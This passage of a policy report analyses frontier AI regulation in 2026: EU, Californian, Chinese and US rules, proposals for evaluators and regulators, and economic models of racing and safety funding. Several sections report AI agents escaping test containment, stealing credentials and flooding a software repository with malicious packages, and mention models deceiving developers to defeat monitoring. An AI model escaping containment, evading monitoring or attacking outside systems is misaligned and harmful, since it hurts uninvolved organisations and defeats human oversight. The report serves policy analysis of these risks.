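Britain still relies on cooperation for testing. Narayan said UK AISI had resumed tests of frontier models after the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using them. A British law could require a company to hand over a model, but the American government could still forbid the company to do so.

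China has binding rules for AI services, but they deal mainly with content, data and registration. Under interim measures from 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion have to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures exempt research and development that doesn't reach the Chinese public, so an accident in a laboratory could fall outside them. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which official bodies released in September 2025, addresses frontier risks more directly. It lists loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction as risks, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

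### One release under three sets of rules

A hypothetical Californian company has $2 billion in annual revenue and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times California's threshold and 30 times the EU's. The model is excellent at finding software flaws. The company has signed the EU's code and wants to release the model in Europe and the United States in December 2026.

**Training.** The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the EU threshold. California requires it to publish a framework covering its frontier models. At the federal level, it may ask whether the NSA would designate the model as covered, but it doesn't have to.

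**Internal use.** For several months, engineers use the unreleased model to write code. California's law clearly applies, because the company's framework must cover internal use and the company must send summaries of its risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company that does little assessment will have little to report. The executive order requires nothing, and it is less certain whether the EU's rules apply, since the model is not yet on the European market.

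In a hypothetical accident, an agent escapes during a test and steals passwords from another business, causing $2 million in damage but no injuries. Three of the four branches of California's definition of a critical safety incident don't apply because they require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the company judges itself.

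The Commission would probably expect a report if the victim is European. If the victim is in Texas and the company never sells the model in Europe, the company may not have to report under any of the three sets of rules, though ordinary laws on hacking and data breaches might still apply. New York's 72-hour deadline would not change this after 1 January, because New York uses the same definition as California.

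**Release.** The company must send the AI Office its model report before the model goes on sale in Europe. In California, it can publish its transparency report on the day of release. Neither the AI Office nor California has to approve the release. The company can also offer the federal government 30 days of early access, which would probably be wise after what happened to Fable 5.

If the company had only $100 million in revenue, its basic duties under EU law would be the same. California would no longer require a framework or summaries of internal risk, although a small company can train a model just as dangerous as a large one's. The revenue test spares young firms heavy paperwork but leaves that gap. If the model were dangerous in biology instead of computer security, there would be no federal review, but the other rules would stay the same.

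### Enforcement so far, and the dispute over testing

The attack on Hugging Face in July was the first serious test of the EU's reporting duty. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. The Institute for Law & AI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the AI Office.

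The wording of the AI Act partly explains this uneven record. Its definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for finished AI systems before they added the rules on general-purpose models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so stolen passwords might not count. The Commission's guidelines and the code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

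The Commission has moved slowly towards enforcement against OpenAI and Anthropic. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that it was in talks with both companies by 31 July. In October it sent them formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November and wants to know how many incidents occurred, which ones affected European companies and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that officials were studying the replies. The Commission has not fined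 either company.

A formal case would depend largely on whether the act covers research. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, so that accidents during testing fall outside it. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official responded that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

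Under the official's reading, a developer would come under the act only after its containment had failed, although the precautions that matter have to be in place before the test begins. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead treating the break-ins as evidence of poor risk assessment during internal research. This fits the purpose of the act better, and Article 55 does require providers to assess and reduce risks that arise from a model's development. But a court would have to apply that duty to work that the companies will describe as exempt.

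OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, while the attack was under way, but never planned to release the internal prototype. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Sol's part in the attack brings the whole incident within the act, so a proper report would have to cover the prototype too. It considers the law much less certain for an incident involving only unreleased models. The companies might add that the attack happened before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, though the duty to report already existed.

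Companies are reasonably concerned that a rule punishing every mishap would discourage thorough testing, since the act requires them to attack their own models in tests, often with safeguards switched off. That is a good reason for leniency towards a company that takes precautions and reports promptly, but a weak one for exempting break-ins at other organisations, whose owners never agreed to take part in the research.

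In California, outsiders cannot yet tell how well developers comply. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services need not publish its first yearly overview, which will omit companies' names, until January 2027. The state has already found fault with the law's definition of a critical safety incident, and Executive Order N-9-26 tells officials to recommend a new one that would include loss of control of the kind seen at Hugging Face.

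The Institute for Law & AI proposes that California require a report whenever a model evades its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not anyone is hurt. The proposal would also require developers to maintain reasonable means of detecting incidents and would extend reporting to all their general-purpose models. Extending reporting matters because OpenAI has not disclosed whether the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack crossed SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold. If it did not, the law would not have required a report even if people had been injured.

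## Who should write and enforce the standards?

The laws that bind frontier developers mostly let them write their own safety rules. When American officials wanted to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, they had to use export controls, which were meant for something else. Anthropic says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, according to the partisan site Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

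There are five main proposals for who should write and enforce the standards. The Trump administration wants companies to police themselves. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded body under federal oversight. OpenAI wants a government evaluator without the power to block a release, while Anthropic wants a regulator with that power. The fifth proposal is to rely on formal standards bodies and international institutions.

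| Proposal | Who writes the text | Who tests | Who pays the tester | What happens on failure | How the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies alone | Each company | The company and auditors it picks | The company | The company decides; victims may sue | When the company chooses |
| Industry body (Hassabis) | The body, at first with developers' help | The body, with federal agencies | Mostly the industry | Nothing compulsory at first; later, no US release | New tests, perhaps every quarter |
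| Government evaluator (OpenAI) | Congress sets duties; CAISI sets testing standards | CAISI and assessors it certifies | Taxpayers fund CAISI; developers hire yearly auditors | CAISI recommends fixes; the developer decides | CAISI revises its methods |
| Regulator (Anthropic) | Congress and an agency; developers write their own frameworks | Independent evaluators, later perhaps the agency | Developers, a pooled fund or the government | Fines, bans on new models, limits on existing ones | The agency reviews who is covered at least yearly |
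| Formal standards bodies | Committees of national experts | Certification firms | Usually the company | The company loses its certificate | ISO reviews each standard every five years |

### Companies on their own

President Trump described his approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord, which six companies signed in September, relies on the companies' own auditors and boards.

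David Sacks has made the fullest case for this approach. He left his post as White House AI adviser in March and chairs a presidential council on science and technology. In September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for slower AI development, Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his argument that the two companies are the frontier, so they can slow it without anyone's permission. He added that they would face enormous legal claims if a model enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably.

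Both companies have slowed down somewhat. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, according to the technology analyst Michael Parekh (2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January so it could improve security and alignment, and that it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

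A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it starts to hurt its business. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

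The argument about rivals may well be correct, but it undermines the case for self-regulation. If a promise makes sense only when competitors make the same one, someone has to hold all of them to it. InfoCom reports that Amodei now argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. His own company had retreated from its voluntary commitments nine months earlier.

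Anthropic's current plans also suggest how much a company will do voluntarily. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successors, but Anthropic's own trial uses a 14-day wait.

Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval process, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. New European rules that take effect on 9 December 2026 use a strict version, under which victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable, but only when they fail to take reasonable care.

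Lawsuits work best when a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion causes a disaster that does $5 trillion in damage. Its owners can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so they have too little reason to prevent the disaster. Liability can usefully supplement safety rules, but it can't replace them for catastrophic risks.

### A financial watchdog for AI

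The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

Under his plan, a model would count as frontier based on its benchmark scores, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights are public. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in a serious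 situation.

The main advantage is that industry can supply the substantial funding Hassabis thinks the body needs to hire world-class experts and run large-scale tests.

Early on, Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the plan, Altman called it "thoughtful", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped to draft a version under the SEC (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026). Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Even Sacks saw merit in the idea at first, but by August he was calling it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and dismissing the self-regulatory label as "a total fig leaf" (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). In September the White House backed its voluntary accord.

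FINRA's enforcement record is open to criticism. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. Consultants who examined public records found at least 13 that they thought deserved the label.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy see a closer parallel in credit ratings. A company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it, and this arrangement damaged public trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts of interest by giving public members a majority on its board, but those members' interests can change over time.

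Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom have advised US security and standards agencies on AI, therefore propose dividing the work. AI companies would not fund the work of defining "safe". They would pay for shared testing equipment, and research institutes and civil-rights groups would run the evaluations. Each company would make a single commitment, lasting several years, to provide both money and access to its models, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Access would include unreleased models, which matters because the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal testing.

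They also point out that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies and that some of its findings would be national security secrets, problems FINRA has never faced. They propose deciding who may see such findings before the body makes any.

The move from voluntary to compulsory testing is the weakest part of Hassabis's plan. He doesn't say who would decide that the tests had been shown to work, so the voluntary stage could last indefinitely. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio has asked for a clear timetable and independent audits. Congress could set the timetable by writing a date into the law.

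### An evaluator without a veto

Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that nobody had evaluated, so a company with government customers would have another reason to cooperate.

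Publicity can be an effective sanction. If a company released a model against CAISI's advice, it would give its customers a reason to leave and strengthen its victims' lawsuits. But publicity works slowly, and no one can recall a model once its weights are public.

OpenAI wants a civilian agency in charge, but the White House has assigned risk evaluation to the National Security Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). A civilian evaluator can publish more of its work and cover more than cyberattacks. It would still need secret information about weapons, so OpenAI wants the security agencies to supply staff and data.

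CAISI is far from ready. The administration replaced its first choice of director, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. Kahn reports that some people believe CAISI lost influence as agencies competed to control AI policy. OpenAI says CAISI would first need a permanent legal basis, enough funding, faster hiring at competitive pay, secure computers for classified tests and a director who reports to a cabinet-level official, and proposes adding new duties only as these resources arrive.

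The blueprint also sets a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI misses it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer may release the model without penalty. This would prevent the long queue that Sacks fears, but a government that disliked AI regulation could end the evaluations by underfunding CAISI. A safer rule would let CAISI extend the deadline once if the model looked dangerous in early tests.

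### A regulator that can say no

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block or reverse a model's release.

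Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three. In one version, the agency could act on four grounds:

- The developer has not published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
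- The developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic says lawmakers could limit this power by making the agency go to court for each penalty, or by letting it act alone only in an emergency and for a limited time. They could also bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

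These limits partly address Sacks's most serious objection. He predicts that a federal AI department would hold back models until their developers dealt with "disinformation" and dissenting opinions, and that this would lead to a surveillance and censorship state. An agency confined to Anthropic's four risks could not lawfully block a model over its politics. But Anthropic expects the list of risks to change over time, so the protection depends partly on who can change the list, and Congress should keep that power.

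The drawback of limiting the agency's discretion is that its decisions then depend on the evaluators' judgement. Anthropic also doesn't put a number on "significant risk", so two honest evaluators could agree about a model's abilities and still disagree about whether the agency may act.

Amodei (2026) went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five principles for legislation, including placing evaluators inside the companies. Parekh explains that the government could block a training run as well as a release, which would close a large gap in the June plan. He compares the embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work on a bank's premises and check that it does what it claims. The government would stop models that crossed capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. Amodei had also considered capping the computing power companies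 use for capabilities research, but now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

Parekh calls the combined proposal "something close to a license to train". Some critics want more, including Representative Greg Casar, who responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies. He worries that any company could satisfy the law with a risk report that contains little of substance. Anthropic already wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

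Some members of both parties now support a power to block releases. Before the November elections, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report cited by Freedom Bunker. President Trump could veto the bill. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.

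### Who picks the evaluator?

Evaluator shopping means choosing the evaluator who will ask the fewest questions and give the most favorable verdict. It can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. The model has a 20% chance of passing if its developer is assigned one evaluator at random, but a 67% chance if the developer can consult all five privately and publish only the best result.

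Anthropic proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators would disclose their funding, shareholdings and past jobs. A common industry fund could pay them, and they might have to wait before taking a job with a developer. They would publish their own reviews and could criticise the developer's conduct. This arrangement would be much stronger than the Illinois audit, in which the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

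Anthropic says agencies could assign evaluators to developers at random, but its basic requirement is that each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator, which leaves the choice with the developer. Its "regulatory markets" option, in which several private organisations compete to evaluate models under government licence, would make developers more tempted to shop for a lenient evaluator. A law that uses private evaluators should make random assignment compulsory and require developers to disclose every evaluation they commission.

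Independent evaluators are also of little use without access. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A licensed evaluator with a legal duty of confidentiality would have a better claim to see those secrets than one whose access the company can withdraw.

### Standards committees and a world body

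ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. National standards organisations send experts, many of them from industry, and vote on the text. Separate firms then certify companies that apply. The best-known of these standards, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company can meet this standard and still release a dangerous model, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

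In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission accepts a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the matching legal duties. A committee's text can therefore have legal effect without a vote in parliament. The first standards for the AI Act, which concern high-risk uses such as recruitment, missed their original deadline of April 2025. For frontier models, the EU relied on a code of practice because it could prepare one sooner.

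Formal standards suit things that change slowly, such as the format of an incident report, the records a developer keeps of an agent's actions and the separation of a test network from the internet. They are poorly suited to a list of dangerous abilities or a particular cyber test, because the science behind these changed a great deal between April and December 2026.

China wants a new World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should develop AI together rather than let one dominate it, and he offered Chinese technology and training to developing nations. A global body could give a say to countries that have no frontier developers but would suffer from a pandemic or cyberattack. To enforce a safety standard, however, it would need the United States and China to let foreigners examine their best models, which neither seems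 likely to agree to soon.

Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Kahn points out that American regulation already has this reach in medicines, where many countries rely on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. But a government could still build a dangerous model for its own army without seeking American approval. Nguyen and colleagues also expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to trust a body that American companies pay for, and they would reserve seats for allied governments from the start.

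Smaller international agreements are easier to reach. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't require the two countries to agree on how safe a model should be.

### Would size thresholds protect the big companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of its regulators. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major American airline in 40 years. The article argues that large AI companies can easily afford the fixed cost of an audit, while start-ups cannot. It also points to donors who fund groups that campaign for AI regulation and who have invested in Anthropic.

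In October, Sacks said a bill that Anthropic had written would treat every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Anthropic's June framework is much narrower than that. It covers only developers that train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The table applies this test to four invented companies.

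| Company | Largest model | AI revenue | AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| New start-up | 2 × 10²⁵ | $60 million | $200 million | No |
| Well-funded laboratory with no product | 5 × 10²⁵ | $0 | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| Growing software company | 2 × 10²⁵ | $600 million | $300 million | Yes |
| Large company with small models | 10²⁴ | $5 billion | $2 billion | No |

Sacks is right that computing power gets cheaper, so a threshold of 10²⁵ operations will exclude fewer companies each year. The financial test would still exempt most start-ups. If the October bill dropped that test, his objection would be strong. Townhall complains that Anthropic "clears the threshold and startups do not", but this undermines its own case, because only companies above the threshold have to follow the rules.

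The argument about fixed costs is better. If compliance cost $20 million a year, an invented figure, it would take up 4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.04% at one with $50 billion. The burden would be much heavier for the growing software company in the table than for Anthropic. Lawmakers could phase the duties in above the threshold, or charge a levy in proportion to revenue and use it to pay for everyone's evaluations.

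Capture is more likely to come through the people who write and run the tests. In Hassabis's plan, the leading developers would pay for the body and help write its first tests. He also expects the "Frontier Lab" title to carry prestige, which could help companies sell products. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among competitors. That would give it some influence over which companies get ahead, as the Civil Aeronautics Board had when it controlled which airlines could enter the market. An AI regulator should instead be like the FAA, which judges whether aircraft are safe and doesn't decide how many airlines compete.

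Sacks also says that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent, though METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, including in February over the company's risk report. Any evaluator should disclose such ties, and assigning evaluators at random would prevent any one of them from becoming Anthropic's regular examiner. Self-policing is a weak remedy for capture because it leaves the companies in charge of the rules.

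### Expertise, independence, speed and legitimacy

Companies know the most about their own models, and Nguyen and colleagues observe that expertise in testing has become concentrated in the private sector. An industry body could hire those experts most easily. A government evaluator would struggle to match private-sector pay, but it would have access to intelligence about weapons and attackers that companies lack.

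A government body doesn't depend on developers' money, but it does depend on politicians. Burns lost his post at CAISI because of a past job, and the June export controls came with almost no explanation. Legislation could reduce this dependence by giving the director a fixed term and the evaluator a multi-year budget.

Quarterly tests would keep up with AI far better than a five-year review. Sacks warns that agencies like the FAA take years to approve a product, and that such delays would let China win. A 30-day review would slow developers much less, because they could keep working on their next models in the meantime. The 60- to 90-day wait in Amodei's November plan, however, would delay development itself. Amodei thinks the United States can accept this delay if it also blocks shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

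Legitimacy matters most in deciding how much risk people should have to accept. Neither engineers nor the companies' customers have special authority over that question. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. Elected lawmakers can reasonably act on that view, but they cannot use a poll to choose a cyber test.

Different bodies should therefore do these jobs. Congress should set the limits on risk and the grounds for blocking a model. A technical body without industry money should write the tests and revise them every few months. Evaluators assigned at random should run the tests, funded by a levy on developers, and a public agency should act on the results, subject to appeal in court. Formal standards bodies can write the parts that change more slowly. This plan is closest to Anthropic's proposal, with the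 separation of functions that Nguyen and colleagues recommend. It is harder to set up than any of the simpler plans, and CAISI's troubles suggest that it would take years.

### State law in the meantime

Federal preemption means a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. OpenAI wants federal preemption for frontier AI safety once Congress has passed a comprehensive law. It argues that the risks from frontier AI are national or international, and that a single set of rules gives companies certainty. It calls its approach "reverse federalism" because Congress would adopt rules that states had already tried.

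Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal system were at least as strong as its own framework, and only for the specific functions the federal law covers. In November, Amodei said a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Both companies oppose blanket protection from lawsuits.

A federal law could cancel state rules on the day it took effect, before CAISI had the staff, money and computers to begin compulsory evaluations. In the meantime, developers might face neither federal evaluation nor state enforcement. The delay could be long, as it has been with the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks.

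Waiting would do little harm by comparison, because the three state laws are already close to a single standard. This could change if other states adopted conflicting rules.

Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption of state duties until the federal evaluator has completed, say, ten full evaluations on time and an independent reviewer has confirmed that it has enough staff and access to continue. If the evaluator's funding later collapsed, the state duties would return.

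## Why might safety research need public money, and how much would be worth spending?

A standard can require developers to use existing safety methods, but someone has to pay for developing better ones. Companies already fund some of this work. The case for public money rests on the research they don't fund even though its benefits to everyone else would justify the cost.

### Who gains when research makes AI safer

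A company might turn down safety research that is worth more to the country than it costs. Suppose, for example, that a project costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone by one in 100,000. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, as the Stanford economist Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* At that value, the project is worth $100 to each American and about $34 billion to the country.

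A company worth $2 trillion, roughly the valuation Anthropic may seek when it sells shares, would lose all of that value in a catastrophe. Reducing the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 is therefore worth $20 million to its shareholders, so spending $1 billion to do it would be a bad investment for them. Almost all the benefit goes to people who own no part of the company, which is the externality. Splitting the cost among five companies of this size would still be a bad investment, because together they would gain only $100 million.

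Suppose instead that the project costs $50 million and the company that pays for it publishes the results. The five companies would together gain $100 million, but each would gain only $20 million, so none would pay for it alone and each would rather wait for another to do it. The obstacle in this case is that the finding is a public good. A company could keep it secret and use it to win customers, but then only that company's models would be safer, and a rival's accident could still ruin everyone.

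Companies can be similarly tempted to wait before releasing products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments, but that a large advantage from being first pushes firms to release too early.

The two obstacles have different remedies. Companies could fund the $50 million project themselves if they agreed to split the cost. They have no commercial reason to fund the $1 billion project, however well they cooperate, so a government would have to pay for it or require them to.

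### How a race reduces safety

Safety work also slows a team down in a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a simple model of the resulting pressure to cut precautions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between zero and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

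The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

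s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to four cases.

| Teams | Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
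|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in these cases. Less enmity makes it safer, and so does a higher μ, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The researchers were surprised to find that ignorance also makes it safer. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, but a team without that information has less reason to.

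The model does not include research, but a small change to it shows what research might do. Suppose a new method halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety. Cutting safety then gains a team only half as much speed, so teams choose twice as much safety. In the first row, when nobody knows any capability, both teams would choose complete safety. The five teams in the second row would raise s from 0.2 to 0.4, which still leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Such a method therefore helps most when competition is already fairly mild. A cash grant would do less unless it also reduced the time that safety takes, because the teams are competing to finish first.

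These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one winner and each team chooses its safety level only once, without being able to respond to other teams.

### What the 2026 models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

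In the same model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It can also make AGI safer if there are few competitors, because firms then put some of the money into safety. A general subsidy to AI companies could therefore backfire in a crowded market.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed, g. If the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed, which the model sets at 1, or advance only as fast as the threshold.

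Whether firms race or pace depends on how the risk compares with the profit from running ahead. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. Between those values, either can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

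For example, suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the risk is a constant 0.3 per unit of time whenever the leader is past the threshold. If safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), the limits are 0.5 and 1. The risk is below both, so the firms race. At g = 0.8 the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the risk is between them, so either outcome is possible. At g = 0.9 they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk is above both, so the firms pace themselves. Faster safety progress reduces the extra profit from running ahead, so safety research can encourage restraint as well as make models safer.

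Some research could have the opposite effect. If g stays at 0.8 and a new safeguard halves the risk of going past the threshold from 0.3 to 0.15, racing becomes the only outcome again, because firms have less to fear. Fudenberg and Koh don't model a subsidy, and their firms neither choose nor pay for safety progress. Still, their results suggest that funders should prefer work that makes it safe to build more capable systems over work that only lowers the risk of going past the threshold.

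They also reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information. If firms can hide their progress until they release an AI model, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival finds out. Their analysis lets a firm respond when it sees a rival speed up, which seems closer to how AI companies behave than a single secret choice.

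*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to estimate how much safety research can reduce risk while companies keep racing. It borrows a scenario in which development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe and companies use 5% of their computing power for safety. If a rule raised every company's share to 25% but they kept racing, the risk would fall to about 54%. If a common rule slowed them all to the pace that is best for them jointly, it would fall to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption, and many experts would call it far too high. But if the comparison is even roughly right, funding research cannot replace a limit on speed.

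The models differ on how much one careful company can achieve. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partially, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. Anthropic seems to share Gan's view. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's share prospectus indicates that it will not pace development alone.

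### What customers already pay for

The best argument against a subsidy is that customers will pay for controllable AI. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so it can afford to build them.

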